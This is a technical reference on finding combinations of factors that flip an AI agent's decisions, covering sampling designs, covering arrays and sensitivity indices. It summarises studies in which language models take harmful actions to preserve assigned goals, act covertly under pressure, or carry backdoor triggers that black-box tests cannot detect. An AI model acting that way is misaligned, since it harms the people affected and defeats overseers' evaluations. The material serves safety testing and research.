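Kucherenko and colleagues used the methods to estimate averages of mathematical functions and measured how quickly the error fell as the number of points, N, grew. If the error is proportional to N^(−α), a larger α means it falls faster. For a function of 100 equally important inputs with weak interactions, α was 0.50 for random points, 0.75 for Latin hypercubes and 0.94 for Sobol' points. Quadrupling the number of points would halve the error with random points and cut it by a factor of 3.7 with Sobol' points.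 For a function of ten strongly interacting inputs, the values were 0.47, 0.50 and 0.64. The researchers recommend Sobol' points when the type of function is unknown. That is good advice for estimating averages, but Sobol' points may not bring a similar gain in finding a small region.

### The chance of hitting a flip region

Suppose a single point, drawn by some rule, lands in the flip region with probability p, the *hit probability*. The point misses with probability 1 − p. If the tester draws N points independently, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of finding at least one flip is

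1 − (1 − p)^N.

For a 95% chance, N must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

With uniform random points, Case A has a hit probability of 0.10%, so the tester needs about 3,000 points. Case B has a hit probability of ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/64 and needs 191. At five runs per point, that is about 15,000 runs for Case A and 955 for Case B. The nine irrelevant factors in Case B don't affect the answer, because they don't change p. (How p itself depends on the number of factors is a separate question.)

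These figures assume that the tester recognises every flip they reach. If the agent still makes its baseline choice in 30% of runs at a flipped point, a majority of five runs will show the flip only 84% of the time. Multiplying p by 0.84 to account for this raises the requirement in Case B from 191 points to 228.

Software testers use the same calculation when they look for inputs that make a program fail. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) gives the average number of random tests needed to reach the first failure as 1/p, so Case B takes 64 points on average. The number varies widely between searches. It follows a geometric distribution, according to *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* (Chen, Kuo and Merkel, 2004), so about one search in twenty in Case B would still have found no flip after 190 points.

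Spreading the points evenly can raise the chance of finding at least one flip. If each of the N points still has probability p of being a flip, that chance can't exceed the expected number of flips, N × p. In Case A, 25 independent points have a 2.49% chance of success, and no arrangement of 25 points that treats every region equally can do better than 2.52%.

Longer searches leave more room for improvement. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) describes a method that draws several random candidates each time and tests the one farthest from all earlier tests. The idea is that failures usually cluster, so a point far from known successes is more likely to fail. On most of 12 numerical programs containing deliberate errors, the method needed 30 to 50% fewer tests than random sampling to find the first failure.

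They also report a proof that no method can save more than half of the tests without information about where the failures are. If a tester knows the exact size and shape of the flip region but not its location, the best strategy is a regular grid in which each test rules out a separate fraction p of the possible locations. That takes at most 1/p tests, and about half as many on average. In Case B, perfect spreading could therefore reduce the average from 64 points to about 32.

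Even this gain is uncertain when there are many factors. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 studies that used simulated numerical inputs. Of these, 96% included tests with two inputs, but no more than four studies tested any particular number of inputs above four.

### Sampling only the corners

A tester can gain much more by changing where the points fall. One option is to sample only random corners of the space, which also did better than random chains. In Case A, this raises the hit probability to 79/4,096, or 1.9%, because extreme values add up faster. In Case B, it raises the probability to 1/8, because each of the three conditions holds half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

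The one-at-a-time design used 25 points at the depot, so the table compares all three methods at that cost.

| Method | Case A, 25 points | Case B, 25 points | Points for a 95% chance (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time | 0% | 0% | never |
| Uniform random points | 2.5% | 33% | about 3,000; 191 |
| Random corners | 39% | 96% | 154; 23 |

Corners work well here because both flip regions extend all the way to the limits of the relevant factors, but they miss flips that occur only at middle values. Suppose a third version of the agent treats the supplier's record (x8) differently. If earlier batches rarely failed, the agent trusts this one and sends it. If they failed very often, the depot already inspects every batch on arrival, so the agent also sends this one. It holds the shipment only when x8 is between 0.3 and 0.7. No corner can reveal this flip, and the one-at-a-time design misses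 it as well. A uniform random point hits it 20% of the time, so 25 such points have a 99.6% chance of hitting it at least once.

Corners also cannot show where a threshold lies, and setting every factor to an extreme value at once can make a prompt implausible. Two-level designs, described in the next section, choose the corners systematically instead of at random.

### AIProbe: separating bad decisions from impossible tasks

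Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, used Latin hypercube samples to test agents in games and simulators. Their tool, AIProbe, looks for cases in which an agent fails to finish a task or enters an unsafe state, then tries to determine whether the agent was at fault.

In Lava, one of the five test domains, an agent must cross a grid without stepping on lava. AIProbe first draws a Latin hypercube sample of environments, varying the size of the grid and the number of lava tiles. For each environment, it draws a second sample of tasks, varying the positions of the lava tiles, the start and the goal. For categorical factors, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into one segment per category and samples from that range.

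An independent planner then attempts each task without using the agent's policy or model of the world. It tries sequences of actions in the simulator and backtracks when one leads to an unsafe state. If the planner finds a safe solution and the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If no solution exists, it records an environment error. Like the easier traffic in Eniser and colleagues' driving tests, this check avoids counting a failure against the agent when no decision could have been right.

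The researchers compared AIProbe with two fuzzers, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, which start from a set of scenarios and keep altering them. AIProbe tested 10,000 scenarios for each random seed, while each fuzzer ran for 12 hours per seed and tested many more. These are the average numbers of distinct anomalies in the standard agents, using ten seeds for AIProbe:

| Domain | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | AIProbe |
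|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9 | 17 | 54 |
| Three agents sharing a space | 52 | 85 | 139 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 126 | 658 | 7,880 |
| Flappy Bird | 3,125 | 1,377 | 7,277 |
| Lava | 2,160 | 213,585 | 6,776 |

AIProbe found the most distinct anomalies in four domains, and CureFuzz found by far the most in Lava. In the aircraft domain, both fuzzers found more anomalies than AIProbe if duplicates are counted (183 and 268, against 54), but most of theirs were duplicates.

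The planner's results change what some of these numbers mean. In Lava, an average of 6,815 of the 10,000 tasks were impossible and the standard agent made no errors on the rest, so every anomaly AIProbe found there came from the environment. In Flappy Bird, the planner could not classify most scenarios because it ran out of time on about 7,700 of them. It was more informative in the domain with three agents, where the standard agents made about 98 errors on possible tasks and agents that could not see one another's positions made about 4,700.

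Some of these counts are uncertain because the study reports different numbers in different places. In the aircraft domain, it first reports 54 anomalies for AIProbe, then 483 in a later comparison. In Flappy Bird, it first reports 7,992, including repeats, then about 1,240. The study also doesn't compare Latin hypercube samples with ordinary random ones, so AIProbe's lead over the fuzzers may come from sampling broadly rather than from the Latin hypercube itself.

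In the later comparison, the researchers replaced the Latin hypercube with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to write 10,000 scenarios in which the agent would probably fail. These scenarios produced ten times as many anomalies in the aircraft domain (4,890) but covered a much smaller part of the space. A tester who only wants examples of failure may prefer such a targeted search. But the share of flips in a uniform random sample estimates the size of the flip region, while the share of failures in a targeted search doesn't estimate how common failures are.

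### Twelve factors and 7.4 million combinations

In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, the numbers of values for the 12 factors multiply to

2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 6 × 2 × 8 × 8 = 7,372,800 combinations,

although only four of the 11 work settings used all twelve factors. The 628,653 samples average about 2,500 for each pairing of a model with a setting, and the actual numbers range from 122 to 9,844. Even in a setting with all twelve factors, 2,500 samples cover at most one combination in 3,000.

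That is still enough to estimate average effects, because every sample provides evidence about all twelve factors. The scenario included a goal conflict in 75% of draws, so 2,500 samples contain about 1,875 with a conflict and 625 without. The other factors vary independently, so they are similar on average in the two groups. If the model misbehaves about 20% of the time, the difference between the groups has a standard error of roughly 1.8 percentage points. Adding a thirteenth factor would at least double the number of combinations, but it would hardly change the standard error.

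The researchers combined the data in a logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each factor on the log-odds scale. Instructions that gave the AI a goal, and conflicts between its values and people's, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect. More capable models were generally more sensitive to goal conflict, although individual models differed widely.

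Much of that trend came from a single setting, in which a user asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification first. This counted as misbehaviour because the decision was urgent, but it may have been sensible. When the researchers removed the four settings where innocent explanations like this were most plausible, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

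In 10 of the 11 settings, GPT-5 did nothing that counted as misbehaviour, so the samples from those settings can't show which factors would make misbehaviour more likely.

Rare combinations are much harder to study than average effects, and here the sampling rule matters. The researchers did not give each value an equal chance. They favoured conditions that they expected to produce misbehaviour, such as goal conflict and threats to the AI. (This can introduce a bias of its own, which a later section discusses.) Suppose a tester wants to know what a model does when it has no stated goal, no goal conflict and no threat, and its instructions require it to consult people when uncertain. The chance of drawing that combination is

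0.11 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.034%.

In 2,500 samples, the hit rule gives a 58% chance of seeing the combination at least once, and a single run gives very little information about a rate. If every value had been equally likely, the combination would have come up about 42 times. The researchers point out that even a uniform rule depends on which options the tester lists. For instance, if an instruction has five versions, splitting one of them into three similar wordings raises its share of the samples from 1/5 to 3/7.

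A regression that adds up separate effects would also miss a flip like the one in Case B. Järviniemi and colleagues ran one exploratory test for interactions, checking whether the fact that the forbidden action would succeed had a larger effect when the AI had a goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions, or under particular reasoning instructions. They found no significant interactions and did not look further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than main effects.

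In another check, they ran some combinations 30 times each, for a few pairings of models and settings, to estimate how much of the variation in behaviour any function of the factors could explain. On average, a regression that also included factors specific to each setting explained about half of that amount. Interactions may explain part of the rest, and so may details the regression left out, such as which transcripts a model received to review.

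## Finding flips that need several changes together

Two factors interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. A regression that only adds up separate effects, like the main one in Järviniemi and colleagues' study, can't detect this. Measuring an interaction takes four points: the baseline, each change alone, and both changes together. If f is the output, the interaction is

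f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(baseline).

This is zero when the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

### An interaction on one scale can vanish on another

Suppose the depot agent's margin, measured in log-odds, starts at 3. Strong signs of damage lower it by 2, and so does bad weather.

| Point | Margin | Share of runs that send |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 95% |
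| Strong signs of damage | 1 | 73% |
| Bad weather | 1 | 73% |
| Both | −1 | 27% |

The interaction is −1 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 0 in the margin, but 27 − 73 − 73 + 95 = −24 percentage points in the share of runs. The results differ, even though both columns describe the same agent, because the curve that turns margins into probabilities is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. The second drop of 2 in the margin therefore lowers the share more than the first. Effects can also add up in percentages but interact in log-odds, as they do if the share falls from 90% to 60% with either change alone and to 30% with both.

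The simple planner from the start of this reference is another example. It takes the certain loss of 50 when p × w × 300 is more than 50, where p is the probability of the larger loss and w is the weight on it. Measured in money, the margin has an interaction because p multiplies w. But the planner makes the same decisions if the margin is written as ln p + ln w + ln 6, which has no interaction.

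Some interactions remain after any rescaling that keeps the margins in the same order. Suppose that giving more weight to patients (x2) pushes the depot agent towards sending when the clinic has almost run out of stock, but towards holding when the clinic has plenty. No such rescaling can reverse the direction of either push. A one-at-a-time design might also miss the factor entirely if it holds stock at a middling level, where the two pushes could cancel.

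### Small effects that add up, and effects that need each other

Several changes can therefore flip a decision together for either of two reasons. In Case A, the decision flips because seven or more small effects on the margin add up, without interacting. In Case B, if the margin stays flat until the last condition is met, the flip comes entirely from an interaction among three factors.

A tester who can read the margin can check whether the factors interact by measuring how much each change lowers it alone, as in the one-at-a-time design, and adding up these drops. If the total is far from the drop when all the changes are made together, the factors interact.

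An agent's choices alone don't show whether single changes can reveal the danger. Imagine an agent whose margin starts at 2.5 and drops by 1 for each of Case B's three conditions that is met. It would hold the shipment at exactly the same points as the original agent, but because its margin is additive, testing the three changes one at a time would reveal the danger. The tester therefore needs to know whether anything measurable moves before the flip. If nothing does, the tester has to try combinations.

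### Full and fractional factorials

A *full factorial* design tests every combination of a few chosen values for each factor. With only a low and a high value each, the depot's twelve factors need 2^12 = 4,096 points, or 20,480 runs at five per point. The design finds the flips in both cases and measures every interaction between those values.

A *fractional factorial* tests a carefully chosen part of the full design. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give a four-point design for three on-off switches, which would need eight points in full. Here it is with the three factors that matter in Case B:

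| Point | x5 (damage) | x6 (laboratory) | x1 (money) | x5 × x6 | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | send |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | send |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | send |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | hold |

The x1 column is exactly the opposite of the x5 × x6 column, so we can't tell from these four points which one is responsible for a change in the decision. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. The agent may hold the shipment because damage and the laboratory act together, with money irrelevant, or the low weight on money may be essential. To find out, we need a fifth point with x1, x5 and x6 all high.

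The tester was also lucky to find the flip. The other four corners are an equally good half of the full design, but the agent sends the shipment at all of them.

### Orthogonal arrays and covering arrays

The four-point design is an *orthogonal array* of strength two, meaning that for any two factors, every combination of values appears equally often (here, once). In an array of strength t, the same holds for any t factors.

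Exact balance is hard to achieve with many factors or unequal numbers of values. A *covering array* of strength t only requires every combination of values of any t factors to appear at least once. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, 13 tests cover every combination of any three out of ten two-valued factors, while a full factorial design takes 1,024. With four values per factor, covering every three-way combination takes 151 tests, or more than 900 if they are chosen at random.

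These designs are efficient because each test covers many combinations at once. One point with twelve factors contains 66 pairs and 220 triples. (How the size of an array grows with the number of factors is a matter for the next section.)

If a decision flips whenever t factors take particular values, regardless of the other factors, a covering array of strength t will find the flip, but only if the array includes those values. A two-valued array would miss the flip in the earlier example, where the agent holds the shipment only when the supplier's record is between 0.3 and 0.7.

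### Twenty-four points for twelve factors

An array of strength three is enough for Case B, and for twelve two-valued factors it takes only 24 points. The starting point is a *Hadamard matrix*, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two columns agree in exactly half of the rows. A 12 by 12 version is easy to write down:

1. Write + + − + + + − − − + − for x1 to x11.
2. Make ten more rows, each time moving every sign one place to the right and the last sign to the front.
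3. Add a twelfth row of eleven minuses.
4. Put + in every row for x12.

The tester then adds twelve more rows by reversing every sign, which makes 24 points.

For any three factors, each combination of values appears at exactly three of the 24 points. Let a, b and c be a point's values for the three factors, and let r, s and t be the values the tester is looking for. The product (1 + ra)(1 + sb)(1 + tc) is 8 if all three match and 0 otherwise, so its sum over the 24 points is eight times the number of matches. When the product is multiplied out, the 1 contributes 24 to the sum. Terms with one or all three of the point's values cancel between each point and its reverse. Terms with two values cancel across the points because any two columns agree in half of the rows. The sum is therefore 24, which gives 24/8 = 3 matches.

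The array must therefore find Case B, using one point fewer than the one-at-a-time design that could never find it. The agent holds the shipment at points 2, 5 and 21:

| Point | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 | x8 | x9 | x10 | x11 | x12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | + |
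| 21 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | − |

Only x1, x5 and x6 have the same value in all three rows, so the tester can read the cause straight from the table. A similar calculation shows that every combination of values for four factors appears once or twice in the array. Three rows that share three values therefore never all share a fourth, so this works for any three factors. Because each combination appears at least once, the array also finds any flip that depends on four factors at their limits. It can't do this for every set of five factors, which has 32 combinations, more than the array has rows.

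The array is less certain to find the flip in case A. With every factor at a limit, the agent holds the shipment only if at least ten of the twelve values are adverse. The last of the 24 points has eleven plus signs, so if +1 is the adverse direction for every factor, the margin there is −2 and the array finds the flip. But a tester often doesn't know which direction is adverse. If the plus and minus labels are assigned to each factor's two ends at random, the array has a 46% chance of including a point with ten or more adverse values.

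That is still better than the 37% chance with 24 random corners. Any two points in the array differ in at least six factors, while any two corners with ten or more adverse values differ in at most four. The array therefore never places two points in the same flip region in Case A, which random corners sometimes do.

If the tester can read the margin, the array also gives better slopes, because it compares twelve points at a factor's high value with twelve at its low value, while the one-at-a-time design compares one with one. When the margin readings are noisy, this makes the error in each slope about 3.5 times smaller. In Case A, the slopes show which end of each factor is adverse, and a 25th point with all twelve factors at those ends confirms the flip.

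### Sobol' indices

With enough points spread over the whole space, a tester can also calculate how much of the variation in the output comes from interactions. The standard measures are *Sobol' indices*. The first-order index of factor i is

S_i = Var(E[Y | x_i]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the output. To picture it, hold x_i at one value, average the output over all the other factors, repeat this for other values of x_i, and see how much the average moves. The *total* index is

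T_i = E[Var(Y | all factors except x_i)] / Var(Y).

The total index T_i measures how much the output varies, on average, when x_i changes and everything else stays fixed. Subtracting the first-order index S_i gives the share of the variance due to interactions that involve x_i. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that a small difference means the factor has negligible interactions, while a large one indicates strong interactions.

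For the margin in Case A, the first-order and total indices are both 1/12 for every factor, so there is no gap between them. In Case B, with an output of 1 for hold and 0 for send, x1, x5 and x6 each have a first-order index of 4.8% and a total index of 76%, while both indices are zero for the other nine factors. Nearly all of the influence of x1, x5 and x6 therefore comes from interactions.

*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2017) uses the sum of the total indices to summarize how many factors typically act together. The sum is 1 if there are no interactions, and it is 2.3 in Case B.

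The share of variance that counts as interaction also depends on the scale of the output. In Case A, it is about 99% if the output is the decision instead of the margin. A large gap between the indices of a yes-or-no decision therefore doesn't show that the system weighs its goals and facts in a complicated way.

The indices also depend on the inputs' ranges. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example in which one part of the output is sin(x1) × (1 + b × x3⁴). If x1 runs from −π to π, its sine is negative as often as it is positive, so x3 has no effect on average and its first-order index is zero. If x1 runs only from 0 to π, its sine is never negative, so x3 does have an effect on average and its first-order index is above zero.

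They give N × (d + 2) as the number of runs needed to estimate all first-order and total indices, where N is a basic sample size. With N = 1,000, the depot would need 14,000 runs. According to *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, even a single index can take 10,000 runs to estimate to within 10%. If the sample contains no flips, a yes-or-no output has no variance to divide up. The indices are useful for describing a flip region that the tester has already found, but they are an inefficient way to look for one.

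### How many conditions does a software failure need?

Whether an array of strength three or four is enough depends on how many factors a typical flip needs. The largest body of evidence comes from ordinary software. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies, including one of recalled medical devices. They counted how many conditions had to hold for each failure to occur.

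The 2010 NIST guide collects the results for six kinds of software. The table shows the percentage of failures that need no more than the given number of conditions.

| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
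| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers planted the errors in the aircraft software, while the others arose naturally. NIST calls the pattern the "interaction rule": most failures need one or two conditions, and progressively fewer need three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, says that covering all four-way to six-way combinations gives very strong assurance but does not guarantee finding every defect.

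By contrast, *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) found that in train control software, tests covering all pairs caught 52% of the planted faults on average, and tests covering all four-way combinations caught only 60%. Timing may partly explain these low rates, since the programs respond to a sequence of inputs.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rule carries over to AI decisions. A conventional program contains explicit branches, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", and few branches involve many variables. A neural network has no list of conditions like this, and its margin may depend slightly on everything in the prompt. Case A needs at least seven factors, so by the software figures it should almost never happen, but a simple weighted sum is enough to produce it.

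The figures also come from failures that people noticed and understood. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions involved, and a failure that needs seven conditions is probably harder to reproduce and describe than one that needs two. Kuhn and colleagues limit their conclusion to software whose inputs take a small set of values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. An AI agent that reads emails and uses tools over many steps is well outside those limits. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that researchers who test deep-learning systems with covering arrays still rely on the same assumption.

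### Blurred photographs and mistyped questions

A full factorial gives more direct evidence because it shows what a smaller design would have missed. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) ran one on four small open models that answer questions about photographs. It altered each photograph in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and each question in 20 ways (such as typing errors), then tested all 400 pairings. With 1,500 questions, this produced about 2.6 million answers.

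In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly called an object black when the photograph was slightly blurred, and again when some letters in the question were garbled. With both changes at once, it answered brown.

Qwen2.5-VL failed under at least one pairing on 28.7% of the questions it had answered correctly in the original and under all 40 single changes. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 25.8%. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers to those questions were wrong, so an average failure rate would have hidden the problem. Some of the gap between single and paired changes arises because 400 tests give a model more chances to fail than 40. But random error can't explain most of it, because about 90% of the Qwen models' failures recurred in reruns.

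The researchers also checked how well smaller designs would have done with 25 pairings per question. The table gives the share of the vulnerable questions that each design found.

| Choice of 25 pairings | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Pairings that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

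The covering arrays treated the kind and strength of each change as separate factors, giving four in total. Some failures occur only when a particular kind and strength of blur is combined with a particular kind and strength of typing error. Finding one requires the right values for all four factors, but a pairwise array guarantees only that every combination of values for any two factors is tested. Full coverage would have required running all 400 pairings. Prior knowledge about where models fail helped more than covering pairs evenly.

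These changes affect the clarity of the input, not the model's goals or the facts, and Wan and Wang recorded only whether each answer was right. Their results show that joint failures are common in such models, but not whether the failures came from small effects adding up or from interactions between the changes.

### Fourteen goals and eighteen harms

Jaipersaud and Creager's study from November 2026 does separate the two explanations, because it measures the margin. It also crosses a goal factor with a world-state factor. In each conflict, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct can preserve its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The 14 goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harms range from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm gives 252 conflicts. The margin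 here is positive when the model prefers the harmful action.

The researchers first placed the goals on one scale and the harms on another. For all 91 pairs of goals, they asked the model which would be worse to lose. For 231 pairs of harms, which included four extra reference harms, they asked which would be worse to commit. They then gave each goal a number u so that the model's probability of judging goal i worse to lose than goal j was close to 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j))), and did the same for harms. The resulting order matched the model's preference in 99% of the goal pairs and 98% of the harm pairs.

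None of these questions paired a goal with a harm. The test was whether the two scales could predict the margins in the 252 conflicts through the additive formula

margin = α + β × (importance of the goal) − γ × (severity of the harm).

If there is an interaction, a goal's importance counts for more or less depending on the harm. To allow for that, the researchers added a term that multiplies importance by severity. They also tried formulas without the two scales, estimating a separate effect for each goal and each harm directly from the margins. The table gives each formula's R², the share of the variation it predicted in conflicts left out of the fitting.

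| Formula | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 0.234 |
| Harm severity only | 0.302 |
| Importance and severity, added | 0.558 |
| The same, plus importance × severity | 0.592 |
| A free effect for each goal and each harm, added | 0.810 |
| The same, plus a rank-one interaction | 0.888 |

In the last row, each goal has a second number s and each harm has a second number t, and the formula adds s × t. The same difference between harms can therefore change the formula's result more for some goals than for others.

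Adding effects explains most of the variation, and most of what the simple additive formula misses is specific to individual goals and harms. The simple formula also predicted the margins for a left-out goal or harm, with an R² of 0.544 or 0.557. Interactions aren't negligible, though, since the rank-one term captures about two-fifths of what the free additive formula leaves unexplained.

The researchers also looked for harms that the model refuses to trade off at all. Safety training might produce such a refusal for a whole category of harm, like deception or coercion. Giving each category its own adjustment raised R² only from 0.558 to 0.590, which is evidence against category-wide refusals.

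This evidence is encouraging for a tester, but narrow. It covers one model and only two factors, so it can't reveal a three-way interaction like the one in Case B. R² also measures the fit across all the conflicts, so one combination with an exceptional margin would barely change it.

Adding a fictional story to 94 of the conflicts moved the margins as follows:

margin with story = −7.53 + 1.10 × margin without it.

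The slope is close to 1, so the story mostly subtracts a constant, and on this line the system still prefers harm only if the original margin is above about 6.8. At an original margin of 0, the story cuts the probability of the harmful choice from 50% to 0.05%, but at a margin of 12 the probability stays above 99%. The story and the conflict therefore seem to interact strongly in percentages, but they barely interact in log-odds. The line is only an average, though. The rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.69, so some conflicts changed rank.

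The test format also affected how often the model chose the harmful action. Given the same stories, it did so in 47.8% of responses when it described its next step in a sentence and in 73.8% when it had to call a software tool. Among responses that settled the conflict either way, the harmful share rose from 52% to 85%. In a simulated mailbox, the harmful rate was 45.3% when the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option, but 2.8% when the model had to find the facts and work out the option itself. A tester who combines goals and facts in short prompts should therefore repeat the important combinations in the format the system will use.

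### Other factorial tests of language models

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a long-term goal, pressure to succeed, both or neither. The goal alone sharply raised the rate of covert misbehaviour. Pressure alone raised it by 2 to 8 percentage points, and adding pressure to the goal made little difference.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports clearer signs of interaction. It changed one factor at a time from two different baselines, one of which blocked an agent's misaligned actions immediately, and the effects of the other factors depended on the baseline. Both studies measured percentages, so some of what they found may come from the scale, since a change has little room to raise a rate that is already near 100%.

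Small samples make interactions hard to detect. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) crossed three ways of organising a group of agents with two alignment conditions, and ran 25 group discussions for each of the six combinations. If a tester used 25 runs for each of the four combinations of two changes, and the decision rate was near one half, the standard error of the interaction would be 20 percentage points. That is twice the standard error of a main effect from the same runs, so measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect would take four times as many runs. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 5 percentage points would take 400 runs per combination.

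## How the cost grows with the number of uncertain goals and facts

With two values per factor, each goal or fact that a tester adds doubles the number of combinations in the perturbation space. The depot's 12 factors have 4,096 combinations, while 48 factors have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ and 100 have 1.3 × 10³⁰. The number of points that a search needs to test may grow just as fast, or it may barely grow. That depends less on the number of factors, d, than on the shape of the flip region and on whether the tester can tell when a decision is close to flipping.

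### One flipped corner

In the worst case, the decision flips at exactly one of the 2^d corners and the margin is the same at all the others. Every result is then the same until the tester reaches the flipped corner, so earlier results can't help choose the next corner, and even the best search does no better than a list drawn up in advance. If the flip is equally likely to be at any corner, testing m different corners finds it with probability m / 2^d. A 95% chance of finding it requires testing 61 corners with six factors, 3,892 with twelve and 2.7 × 10¹⁴ with 48.

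In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves a more general version for tests that see only a system's inputs and outputs. Suppose a random rule places a share ε of all inputs in a hidden unsafe set. Each query then has probability ε of landing in the set, whatever the tester has learned from earlier ones, so m queries find an unsafe input with probability at most m × ε.

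This result describes the worst case, and most systems are probably easier to search. But someone who trains a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger deliberately creates roughly that worst case. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trigger can appear in every real use and still be practically impossible for a tester to construct.

Another approach is to look for the trigger in the model's internal signals with a detector called a probe. The number of samples required then depends on the probe's accuracy, not on how rare the trigger is. For a probe that is right 90% of the time, Srivastava's formula guarantees an estimate of the risk to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, from about 62,000 samples of real use and as many from the test.

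### Covering the space to a fixed distance

A tester might instead want every possible combination to lie close to a tested one. Suppose each tested point stands for a box around it whose sides are a fraction h of each factor's range. The box fills h^d of the space, so covering everything takes at least

(1/h)^d points.

A regular grid achieves this when 1/h is a whole number. With h = 1/4, it takes 4,096 points for six factors and 16.8 million for twelve. For 25 points to cover the depot's space, even if perfectly placed, each must stand for a box that spans 76% of every factor's range.

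Sobol' points have a similar limit. Kucherenko and colleagues note that the theoretical advantage of these points in estimating averages begins only at around exp(d) points, where d is the number of factors. For twelve factors, that is about 163,000 points. In practice, the advantage often appears with far fewer points because some factors matter much more than others.

Full coverage is also more than most searches need. The flip region in Case B, for example, spans the whole range of nine factors.

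### Many small effects

To see how Case A scales, let the baseline margin grow with the number of factors:

margin = d/4 − 0.5 × (x1 + x2 + … + xd).

With twelve factors, this is the original Case A. The decision flips when the average of the factors exceeds 0.5. Random values tend to cancel out, so such a high average becomes rarer as d grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that limits how far an average of independent values strays from its mean, puts the probability at no more than

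e^(−d/8).

Random sampling therefore needs at least e^(d/8) points on average to find its first flip, whether it draws points uniformly or only from the corners. The true numbers are higher. For large d, each extra factor multiplies the number of points needed by about 1.5 for uniform points and 1.14 for corners. With 48 factors, a 95% chance of finding a flip requires 14 billion uniform points or 27,000 corners.

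A tester who can read the margin avoids this growth. The one-at-a-time design takes 2d + 1 points, and the greedy chain that follows it adds d/2 new ones. For an even number of factors, the total is

2d + 1 + d/2 = 2.5d + 1.

The chain takes 31 points for 12 factors and 251 for 100. Going directly to the corner where all d factors are adverse takes even fewer points, 2d + 2, but the chain finds a flip that needs fewer changes.

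The exponential growth also requires the baseline margin to increase in proportion to d. If the margin stayed at 3 while the tester added more factors with the same effect, flips would become easier to find. About 15% of uniform random points would flip the decision with 100 factors, compared with 0.1% with 12. A long list of uncertainties can therefore mean that the decision is fragile, rather than that flips will be hard to find.

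### A combination of a few factors

Suppose instead that the decision flips whenever t factors are at particular ends of their ranges, as in Case B, where t = 3. A random corner meets all t conditions with probability 2^(−t). By the hit-probability rule, 23 random corners give a 95% chance of finding a particular three-factor flip, whether the system has six factors or 100.

Covering *every* combination of t factors is a stronger requirement. There are C(d, t) ways to choose the factors, where C(d, t) = d! / (t! × (d − t)!), and 2^t settings for each choice. N random corners miss any one of these combinations with probability (1 − 2^(−t))^N. The chance of missing at least one can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the tester can keep it below 5% by choosing N such that

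C(d, t) × 2^t × (1 − 2^(−t))^N ≤ 0.05.

For t = 3, this takes 79 points with 12 factors and 128 points with 100 factors. The number of combinations grows roughly as d³, but each extra point covers an eighth of the remaining ones, so N grows only with the logarithm of d.

The number of random corners needed depends far more on t, the number of conditions a flip is assumed to need, than on the number of factors. Covering all six-factor combinations takes 888 random corners with 12 factors and 1,782 with 100.

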